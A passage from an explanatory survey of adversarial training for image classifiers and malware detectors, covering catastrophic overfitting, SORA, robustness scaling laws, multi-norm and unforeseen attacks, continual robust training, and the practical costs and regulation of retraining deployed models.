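A random start therefore only moves the collapse to a larger perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, at larger budgets. Stopping before the collapse preserves some robustness, but at 16/255 this gave 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD. The ImageNet results fit this pattern less well. Plain FGSM training worked at 2/255 and 4/255, and at 6/255 it was the version with a random start that collapsed.

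Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the two gradients point in different directions. It prevented collapse even at 32/255. But training on the penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, which made FGSM training three times slower. FGSM training already takes about twice as much computation as normal training, so the total is about six times as much, the same as the K + 1 rule gives for five-step PGD.

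### SORA

*SORA*, a paper by Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a way to watch for the same warning sign with less computation. It compares the gradient at the start of the attack step with the gradient at its end. Training already computes the first to make the attack, and it can get the second by continuing the weight update's backward pass through one more layer, to the pixels. The cosine between the two, called PertAlign, therefore takes very little extra computation. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly separated from accuracy under FGSM.

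Teymourian and colleagues also tested a collapsed network, trained with ε = 8/255, with steps of different lengths. Its accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a step of 2/255, as one would expect if the loss peaks close to the image. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has adapted to one step length.

Their training method, SORA, changes the length of the step to fit the surface. Let p be the sign of the gradient g at the start of the step, and g′ the gradient at the end. The slope in the direction of the step is ‖g‖₁ (the sum of the absolute values in g) at the start and p·g′ at the end. If a step of length α takes the slope from 1.0 to 0.5, and the slope keeps falling at the same rate, it will reach zero at 2α. That point is the top of the hill, and so the best length for the attack:

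α* = α / (1 − v), where v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

SORA simplifies this by replacing α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 (about 5/255), and using a running average of v from earlier batches. It therefore needs no extra passes to set the maximum step length for the next batch. SORA caps this limit at 2ε, or 16/255 when ε = 8/255. The limit stays at 16/255 as long as v is above about 0.68, but falls to about 10/255 at v = 0.5 and 5/255 at v = 0. For each colour value of each pixel, SORA then picks a random step length between zero and the limit.

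On CIFAR-10, the limit stayed at its maximum almost throughout, so the adjustment hardly mattered. It mattered a great deal on PathMNIST, a dataset of medical images with fine textures:

| Method (ResNet-18, budget 8/255) | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM (larger random start) | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
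| AAER (penalises abnormal attacked images) | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

When Teymourian and colleagues removed the adjustment, accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. When they removed the random lengths instead, accuracy was 45.4%. The 45.6% and 45.4% figures are about ten points above SORA's AutoAttack result, so a short attack overstates robustness on this dataset.

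The other methods used the single best settings from their original papers, which were not chosen for medical images. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. A method that needs a new search for every dataset can easily take more computation than the PGD training it was meant to replace.

### Training without gradients for the pixels

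Johnson and Rim removed the attack from training. Their method depends on the ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. At each layer, they take the difference between the values before and after the ReLU and pass it through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. This gives a change in the logits to which the network is likely to be sensitive. The training loss penalises the network if adding a multiple of this change to the logits would alter the predicted class.

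An epoch took 12.7 seconds, the same time as training with 2.8 PGD steps would take. This is 8.7 times faster than 40-step training but only about 5% faster than three-step training, and slower than one- or two-step training.

Johnson and Rim tested the method only on MNIST, where it matched three-step PGD training for changes of up to 2% of the image's ℓ2 norm. At that size, even the undefended network kept 98.6% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for both defences, so there was little to defend against. At 15%, the new method had 60.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while three-step PGD training had 72.5% for almost the same computation.

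### How much robustness can more computation buy?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far robustness would rise with larger networks, more images and more computation. They trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the loss on attacked test images. For generated images as good as real ones, the main formula is

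L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither reduces E. Lower-quality generated images increase both B and E.

One study found that adversarially training an image network takes about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), where N is the number of weights and D is the number of images processed, counting repeats. The usual estimate for a language model is 6 × N × D, where D counts pieces of text. The image figure is about 1,300 times larger because the attack multiplies the computation by nine and these networks apply each weight at about 145 positions in an image on average. The network with the record robust accuracy, 73.71%, has 366 million weights and processed 500 million images, so its training took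 about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

Under the formula, the network and the data should grow at almost the same rate, so with 100 times as much computation, both should be about ten times larger. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more images, and it reached 71.59% instead of 70.69%. Halving the network from its best size requires only about 10% more training computation, which is worthwhile for a model that will make many predictions after deployment.

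Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is forecast to level off near 90%, however much computation and data go into training. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly a billion times as much as the record holder used, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs available in 2024. The exact figures deserve little trust because the forecast extends a curve nine orders of magnitude beyond the data. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the required 10²⁷ FLOPs would still make scaling alone impractical for classifying such small images.

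To find out why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that the record-holding network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. On average, the people were right about 64% of the time. Assuming they would also be right on every image the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

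Some attacked images no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid because too few of the four labellers could recognise the right class. In 39% of these, the attack led most labellers to the same wrong answer as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the record holder's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the humans' to 96.46%.

The study tested only three people, all members of the research team. They scored about 25 points higher on the unmodified versions of the same images but still got more than a tenth of those wrong, so roughly a third of their errors on the modified images would have occurred without any attack. No one designed an attack against the people themselves, so 90% is not a measure of human robustness. The agreement between the human figure and the predicted limit could be partly coincidence, but the invalid images show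 that a perfect score at this budget would be meaningless.

The record has stood since 2024, and later improvements have come from using data and computation more efficiently. For example, Huang, Chen and Lin's vision transformer came within two points of the record in 2026 with a sixth as many generated images.

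## Does the protection extend to attacks not used in training?

An attacker can go beyond the attack used in training by searching harder within the same perturbation budget, or by making a kind of change that the budget does not describe, such as warping the image. Networks trained with PGD largely withstand a harder search. For example, the TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues lost almost no accuracy when they ran many more attack steps. As described earlier, networks trained with a one-step attack often fail against a harder search. New kinds of change reduce the accuracy of PGD-trained networks far more than a harder search does.

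Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested a CIFAR-10 network on attacks not used in its training. They had trained it against ten-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its accuracy was 69.7% under AutoAttack, which searches much more thoroughly within the same budget. Accuracy was 44.9% under ReColor, which shifts the image's colours, 28.4% under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, and 2.1% under StAdv, which warps the image by moving pixels a short distance.

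### Why ℓ∞ training can leave other norms open

Each norm allows changes that the others forbid. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, an ℓ∞ attack can make a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, while an ℓ2 attack can move a single value much further than the ℓ∞ budget allows. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the values, so a budget of 2,000 levels lets an attacker move seven values across their whole range, or every value by about two-thirds of a level. ℓ∞ training never changes any value by more than ε, so it does not test how the network responds to large changes in a few places.

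The classifier of 3s and 7s shows that ℓ∞ training can even make another attack easier. The ordinary version had 784 weights of size 0.05, and the adversarially trained version had 60 weights of size 0.2. The table gives the score of a 7 that starts at +4, after the worst attack of each kind. It ignores the limits on pixel values.

| Attack | Fall in the score | Ordinary classifier | After ℓ∞ training |
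|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.25 | ε × sum of the absolute weights | −5.8 | +1.0 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2 | ε × length of the weight vector | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| ℓ1, ε = 25 | ε × largest absolute weight | +2.75 | −1.0 |

ℓ∞ training concentrates the weight on a few reliable pixels, and an ℓ1 attacker can spend the whole budget on exactly those pixels.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in some problems no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. They used a classification problem from Tsipras and colleagues, in which an ℓ∞ attacker can make the many weak features point to the wrong label but cannot flip the one strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 or back. In both positive examples under the ℓ∞ attack and negative examples under the ℓ1 attack, the strong feature usually indicates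 "positive" and the weak features indicate "negative". The two kinds of example have exactly the same distribution, so any classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. Its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations. A classifier that relies on the strong feature fails if a rotation moves that feature to another position. They acknowledge that these problems are much simpler than real data.

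An ℓ1 attacker may make large changes to single pixels, but successful attacks do not always need them. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and added a cap on the change to each pixel value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and undefended network, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. In 11 of the 18, a cap of 8/255 or less preserved at least 95%. Many ℓ1 attacks on undefended networks could therefore have succeeded with small changes to many pixels. The cap's effect on attack success varied more among adversarially trained networks.

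### Training on several kinds of change

The obvious remedy is to train against every attack on the list. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions of this. The "max" version applies every attack to each image and trains on the result with the highest loss, while the "avg" version trains on all the results. For CIFAR-10, they used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual size, and an ℓ1 budget of 2,000/255.

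A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose either norm for each image. Training only on ℓ1 attacks gave 53.1% on this combined test, so protection carried over much better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than in the other direction. Training on both gave 59.4% with "avg" and 61.1% with "max". Without a trade-off, the best possible result would have been 66.2%, the accuracy of the ℓ1-trained network under ℓ1 attack alone. Covering both norms therefore lowered accuracy by about five points with "max". The two networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, which suggests that they memorised images for which they had learned no feature robust to both.

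Computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. By the K + 1 rule, training on two ten-step attacks takes about 21 passes per update instead of 11.

The failure was worse on MNIST, where training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy, partly because of gradient masking. To resist ℓ∞ attacks, the network's first layer learned to ignore pixel values below ε. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an ℓ∞ attacker cannot raise them above this threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, which gives a gradient-based attack no indication that a larger change would work. Gradient-free attacks such as the Boundary Attack revealed the weakness. Multi-step training against several norms therefore does not always prevent gradient masking.

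An attacker can also combine two kinds of change, for instance by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed pixel change. This lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on both rotations and ℓ∞ attacks from 65.7% to 56.0%. Combining ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. This agrees with Tramèr and Boneh's proof that, for a linear classifier, combining two norms gives the attacker no advantage over choosing one of them.

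Newer methods have improved on these results only gradually. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks, called experts, with a router that sets how much each one contributes for a given image. On CIFAR-100, it correctly classified 18.23% of images under all three attacks (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞), compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 39.65%, about two percentage points above the better of the earlier methods.

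### Fog, snow and other unforeseen attacks

A defender can only train on attacks that somebody has already thought of. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers who alter the pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier versions.

One study set aside six attacks for testing only, to measure robustness to attacks not used in training. One is an ℓ1 attack, and another, Elastic, warps the image. JPEG changes the frequencies that the image format stores. Fog and Snow add simulated weather, and Gabor adds a striped noise pattern. The attacker adjusts the settings of each attack to fool the network, which makes a large difference. For example, light snow placed by an attacker caused more errors than heavy random snow.

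Their score for each attack adds up the network's accuracy at six attack strengths and compares it with the best accuracy achieved by training directly on that attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained for that attack. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, mostly with ten-step attacks, and tested them with 200-step attacks aimed at a random wrong class. The budgets are on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

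| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16, and ℓ2, ε = 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training helped against unforeseen attacks. ℓ2 training raised the average score from 14.0 to 50.7 and improved the result for every attack except Fog. But raising the ℓ∞ training budget beyond about 8 made the network worse against the other attacks. An evaluator who looked only at the ℓ∞ score would still have preferred ε = 16 to ε = 4. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to ℓ2 training doubled the computation and raised the best average score by only 0.2.

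Training without any attacks gave some protection. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image, raised the average score of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its clean accuracy.

Training on unforeseen attacks once they are known can weaken a model's resistance to other attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how training on each of 21 attacks affected an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network's resistance to the others. Training on an ℓp attack improved resistance to most semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce resistance to ℓp attacks. Summed over all pairs of attacks, the losses in resistance outweighed the gains.

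A network can lose almost all its robustness when an attacker has enough attacks to choose from. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

### Images with no limit on the change

All the attacks so far start from an existing image and limit the change in some way. Yang Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, removed the original image altogether. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that people and the classifier label differently. Their attack has four steps:

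1. Train an image generator that takes a class label and a list of random numbers, z, which determines the other details of the image.
2. Choose a class, such as "3", and draw a random z.
3. Use gradients to adjust z until the target classifier gives a wrong answer. Penalties keep z near its starting value and keep the image recognisable as a 3 to a second classifier, which was part of the generator's training.
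4. Show the image to five people, and count the attack as a success only if most of them call it a 3.

The linear argument for ordinary adversarial examples also applies here, with the many numbers in z taking the place of the pixels.

| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | Success of PGD | Success of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
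| CelebA (gender from faces) | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

Proofs of robustness did not stop the generated images either. One defence was proven robust on 94.2% of MNIST test images against any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, but 88.8% of the generated images succeeded against it. Yang Song and colleagues point out that this does not break the defence, because the proof does not cover new images.

The success rates for PGD and for generated images measure different things. PGD starts from a given test image and either fools the network or fails. The generated images had already fooled the network when people saw them, so their success rate is mainly the share that people recognised as the intended class. It leaves out the searches that failed before then. The definition of unrestricted adversarial examples also includes ordinary mistakes, so a classifier with 98.4% clean accuracy already has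 some in its test set.

The images were also specific to the network under attack. Another adversarially trained MNIST network correctly classified 93.7% of the images that had fooled the first, so an attacker without access to the model would have succeeded much less often. The datasets were also simple, partly because people can label digits and faces with little ambiguity.

### When a new attack arrives

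If researchers publish an attack that defeats a company's deployed robust model, the company can fine-tune the model on that attack, but this may undo some of its earlier protection. Dai and colleagues call this process continual robust training. They judge a model by its union accuracy, the share of images that it classifies correctly under every attack known so far. They allow robustness to fall for a fixed grace period after a new attack appears, but the defender must then restore it.

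One experiment on CIFAR-10 introduced four attacks in sequence: ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor. The network was first trained on ℓ2 attacks for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned for ten epochs after each new attack appeared. The simplest defence fine-tunes on only the newest attack. Fine-tuning on StAdv raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.1% to 54.5%, but lowered accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. Fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks next restored ℓ2 accuracy to 70.5%, but lowered StAdv accuracy to 11.2%.

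Dai and colleagues reduced this forgetting in two ways. One is to keep training on the old attacks. For each batch, their defence picks one known attack at random, favouring attacks that currently cause a high loss. The other is a penalty they call adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR), which they add to the training loss:

λ · (1/m) Σᵢ max over allowed x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

Here h gives the network's logits, m is the number of images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty measures how far an attack can move the logits from their values on the clean image. It resembles the second term of TRADES, but uses the ordinary distance between logits instead of comparing probabilities. To save time, training estimates the maximum with a one-step attack.

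The justification is a bound on the difference between the network's losses under two attacks. If L₁ is the larger loss and L₂ the smaller, then with high probability

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · (average of d₁ + d₂) + D

For each image, d₁ and d₂ are the largest distances that the two attacks can move the logits. M limits how fast the loss can change as the logits change, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. If both attacks leave the logits close to their clean values, the two losses must be close to each other.

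However, the bound does not guarantee protection against an unknown attack. Training can reduce d₁ for a known attack, but d₂ may stay large if the new attack moves the logits differently. The bound also describes one fixed network, so experiments are needed to measure how much robustness fine-tuning will remove.

The table compares fine-tuning on the newest attack alone with the combined method, which uses both old attacks and ALR. The union column covers all four attacks, including those the defender has not yet seen.

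| Stage | Method | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on ℓ2 | Ordinary PGD | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% | 8.7 |
| | With ALR | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% | 17.2 |
| After StAdv appears | Newest attack only | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% | 2.8 |
| | Combined method | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% | 3.5 |
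| After ℓ∞ appears | Newest attack only | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% | 1.6 |
| | Combined method | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% | 2.9 |
| After ReColor appears | Newest attack only | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| | Combined method | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 3.4 |

ALR's clearest benefit came before any update. The initial network had 48.2% accuracy under StAdv without being trained on that attack, although ALR doubled the initial training time. Dai and colleagues tested StAdv and ReColor with only 20 attack steps, a weaker test than the AutoAttack evaluation they used for norm-bounded attacks, so those figures may be too high. In a separate test with 12 attacks and a weaker penalty, ALR raised union accuracy from 0.1% to only 5.9%.

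The combined method did not entirely prevent forgetting. Its first update, to defend against StAdv, lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 34.0% to 15.4% and halved the union accuracy.

Dai and colleagues got slightly higher final robustness when they fine-tuned without ALR, using the worst of all the known attacks for each image. Union accuracy ended at 36.0%, against 34.9% with the combined method, and the whole sequence took almost the same time (26.8 hours against 26.9). The combined method had higher clean accuracy (87.6% against 83.6%), and its last update took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5. It therefore suits a defender who needs each update to be quick and can spend longer on the initial training.

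Training a network from scratch on the worst of the four attacks gave 37.4% union accuracy but took 61 hours, while training on one randomly chosen attack per batch gave 30.8% in 13 hours. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch outperformed continual training, so the CIFAR-10 results may not hold for harder tasks.

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) also found that protection against past attacks weakens as training continues. Its method adds separate expert modules for new attacks over time and combines their outputs for each input, so the model can learn a new defence without overwriting the weights behind an old one. *Robust CurveMoE* uses similar routing, but for a fixed set of norms instead of a sequence of new attacks.

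### Robust models as a source of attacks

Adversarially trained models can also help an attacker who has no access to the target and must craft adversarial examples on another model, the source, then transfer them. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this on ImageNet with ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small source architectures and eight larger target architectures. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the attacked images, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

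| Source of the attack | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| Adversarially trained models | 13.2% | 26.6% |

Using an adversarially trained source lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by 35 points, but lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by only six. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on similar features, such as the shape of an animal's head or legs, while ordinary models rely more on textures and background details that differ between models. An attack that disrupts the shared features would therefore work on many robust models. They base this explanation on maps of which pixels influenced each model's answer.

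The attacks had a budget of 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used in adversarial training. The targets had little robustness at that size. One adversarially trained network, DenseNet121, fell from 63.5% clean accuracy to 8.1% under a direct PGD attack with a budget of only 5/255. The results therefore do not show whether robust sources also produce better transfer attacks within the budget that the targets were trained to resist. Awad and colleagues also used only one attack method for the main comparison, on 2,000 images, and all four source architectures were small. Still, an evaluator who tests a robust model with transferred attacks should include robust sources, because ordinary ones could make the model look much safer than it is.

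## Why are deployed models hard to retrain?

The owner of a deployed model can respond to a new kind of attack by retraining the model with that attack included. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, list having to retrain for every new attack as a disadvantage of adversarial training, because "it will be hard to update all deployed ML models." They assert this without measuring it, and the difficulty varies a great deal between products. Besides computation, an update needs the original data and code, tests, sometimes a regulator's approval, and delivery to every copy of the model.

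### Data, code and old attacks

Adversarial training requires labelled training images as well as the finished weights, because the attack has to change those images at every step. Some robust models also depend on much more data than the original dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, trained their record-holding CIFAR-10 network on 300 million generated images, which would take up about 0.9 terabytes uncompressed. A company that did not keep such images would have to generate them again.

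The company also needs working code for every attack it has defended against. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, fine-tuning on only the newest attack removed much of the protection against older ones.

The old training settings may not suit retraining against a new attack. Mendes (2022), in *Exploring the Trade-offs to Train Robust Neural Models*, notes that developers choose settings such as the network architecture for ordinary training, with no evidence that the same choices are best for adversarial training. Adversarial training also adds more settings. Mendes considered four budgets, two step sizes, three numbers of attack steps and five shares of attacked images, which makes 120 combinations for PGD.

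### Why malware detectors take so long to harden

Makers of malware detectors have to retrain them regularly even if nobody invents a new attack, because programs change and a detector trained on old ones becomes less accurate. This is called data drift. Adversarial training makes each update much slower.

Adversarial examples for malware detectors can be slow to produce because changing even one byte of a program can stop it from running, whereas an image is still usable after a few pixels change. The attacker has to find changes that preserve the program's behaviour. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that an attack that replaces instructions with equivalent ones took an average of 908 seconds per example. An attack that moves blocks of instructions elsewhere and fills the gaps with instructions that do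 nothing took an average of 487 seconds. A simpler attack, which adds bytes that never run to the end of the file, took about five seconds. The faster training methods developed for images do not help, because they reduce the time spent computing gradients, and most of the time here is spent keeping the program working.

Lucas and colleagues estimated that the earlier approach to adversarial training would take 12 to 463 days of processor time per detector, and 174 days for the best one. Testing would take another 1 to 35 days. In one earlier evaluation, testers attacked 100 malicious programs with each version of each attack and repeated this five times, for each of 39 saved versions of the detector.

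These figures are for a single processor, so they make the expense look larger than it is. Renting one processor core for 174 days at five cents an hour costs about $210, and 64 cores could do the work in under three days if it divides evenly among them. A large security company could afford that, but the delay would be a serious obstacle for a small research group with a few machines.

Lucas and colleagues reduced the computation needed for training by dropping the requirement that training examples be working programs. Their method, GreedyBlock-training, changes whichever bytes most mislead the detector. On average, it used 91% less computation than earlier methods, and the detectors were 54% more robust and 7% more accurate on unmodified files. They also found that measurements requiring little computation, such as the smoothness of the detector's gradients and its resistance to the five-second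 attack, closely predicted the results of computationally intensive attacks (a correlation of at least 0.90). Testers could then run those attacks on only the most promising detectors and find the most robust one with 20% to 50% of the usual computation.

### An update can let old attacks back in

A new model can be better on average and still fail on inputs the old model handled correctly. Researchers call these failures negative flips. *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* reports that they also occur under attack, so some attacks that used to fail can succeed after an update meant to improve robustness.

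Suppose testers run the same 1,000 attacks against the old and new models. The old model resists 500 and the new one resists 550, so robust accuracy rises from 50% to 55%. But the new model may have learned to resist 100 attacks that used to work while becoming vulnerable to 50 that used to fail. An attacker who saved the 500 failed attacks could send them again, and one in ten would now succeed. These new vulnerabilities can't be seen from robust accuracy alone, so testers need to compare the two models on each input.

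The same problem affects malware detectors. *Regression aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* tested five methods of updating a detector step by step, using three datasets and four detectors. After the updates, the detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had caught before. The proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss that discourages these reversals.

*Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (2024) says that Windows detectors can be either partially updated or slowly retrained from scratch. It warns that even a more robust detector may misclassify threats that its predecessor caught. One alternative is to leave the old detector unchanged and add a separate filter for adversarial programs, so that behaviour on ordinary files changes as little as possible.

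### Who has to approve the change?

Even without a regulator, somebody should check an update before release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned continuously from Twitter users, who soon taught it to post racist messages. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that Microsoft could have greatly reduced this risk by screening the incoming data and having people review each new version. They consider the cost of such reviews minor compared with the public damage.

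Some industries require much more demanding checks. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, note that meeting the usual standards for safety-critical products by testing alone would take billions of samples for every change to a model. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a billion inputs requires about three billion consecutive inputs without an error, and the count restarts after each update. Image classifiers with 94% clean accuracy fall far short of this standard, even without an attacker.

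Updating a model in a regulated product may also require official permission. In the United States, the maker of a medical device may need a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has allowed the maker to agree on a "predetermined change control plan" with the FDA. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without a new application.

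The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Once the rules for these systems apply, a provider will have to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

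Under both laws, a company benefits from planning its updates in advance. It could describe how it will retrain on stronger versions of known attacks and set a minimum clean accuracy that each update must reach. Such a plan is much harder to write for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet. Adversarial training also changes weights throughout the network and usually lowers clean accuracy, so a company cannot assume that a regulator will treat the update as a minor security fix.

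### Delivering the update

A company that runs its model on its own servers has to replace only the copies it controls. If the model is inside a product that customers own, each device has to receive the new version, and any device that misses the update stays vulnerable.

Retraining changes nearly all of a model's weights, so each device usually needs a complete new copy. MobileNetV2, with 2.3 million weights, takes up about 9 megabytes at the usual precision, so sending it to a million devices means transferring about 9 terabytes. For the record-holding CIFAR-10 network, with 366 million weights, the total would be about 1.5 petabytes.

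Cylance sold an antivirus product that combined a machine-learning detector with a list of harmless features, which it used to avoid false alarms. Anyone with a copy could work out which features were on the list and add them to malware, which the product would then classify as harmless. Raff and colleagues regard robust machine learning as one of the few workable defences in this case, and Cylance reportedly used it as part of the fix.

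A product that ships with its model gives attackers a copy to study, so it needs robustness more than a hosted model does. Such products also take the longest to update.

### Attacks in seconds, training in hours

Meyers and Saleh Sedghpour's team argue that the defender faces a basic disadvantage because an attacker can find an adversarial example in seconds, while training takes hours or days. They express this as a ratio, which they call the TRASH score:

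score = training time per training image / expected time to find an adversarial example

They consider a model broken if the score is far above 1, because attacking it then takes less time than training it. They estimate the expected attack time with survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that engineers use to predict when a part will fail.

One study tested networks with 18 to 152 layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a single GPU. The defences were adding noise to the training images, adding noise to the outputs, refusing to answer when confidence was low, and reducing the precision of the input. None consistently did better than no defence, and every configuration did very badly against PGD and the single-step gradient attack. Deeper networks withstood attacks slightly longer, but mostly because they took longer to run, which also slowed the attacker down.

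Meyers and colleagues left adversarial training out of their experiments because it takes too long, so their results do not show how it would score, but a rough calculation suggests that it would score badly. As in the earlier training estimate, an ordinary weight update takes 3 units of computation and an attack step takes 2. The table is based on 100 epochs of training and a ten-step attack. If the attack fails, the attacker tries another image.

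| Network | Training per image | Attack success | Expected cost of a success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 300 units | 100% | 20 units | 15 |
| Adversarially trained, ten steps | 2,300 units | 50% | 40 units | 58 |
| Imaginary defence with no extra training cost | 300 units | 1% | 2,000 units | 0.15 |

The adversarially trained network stops half of the attacks but scores worse than the undefended one, because it takes almost eight times the resources to train and only twice the resources to attack. Meyers and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt defences that need long training.

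It could equally be a reason to doubt the score. The developer trains the network once to protect every input it will ever receive, whereas the attacker has to repeat the attack for each new image. Meyers and colleagues compare their approach to cryptography, where a cipher counts as broken if an attack takes a fairly small amount of time. But cryptographers judge that time against the resources an attacker has, not against how long the cipher took to design.

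Comparing seconds with hours also leaves out the time people spend inventing attacks. Running a known attack takes seconds, but designing one against a new defence can take skilled researchers much longer. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences and concluded that this work could not be automated. Attackers do have a speed advantage once an attack is published, because anyone can use it immediately, while the defender still has to train, test and deliver a new model.

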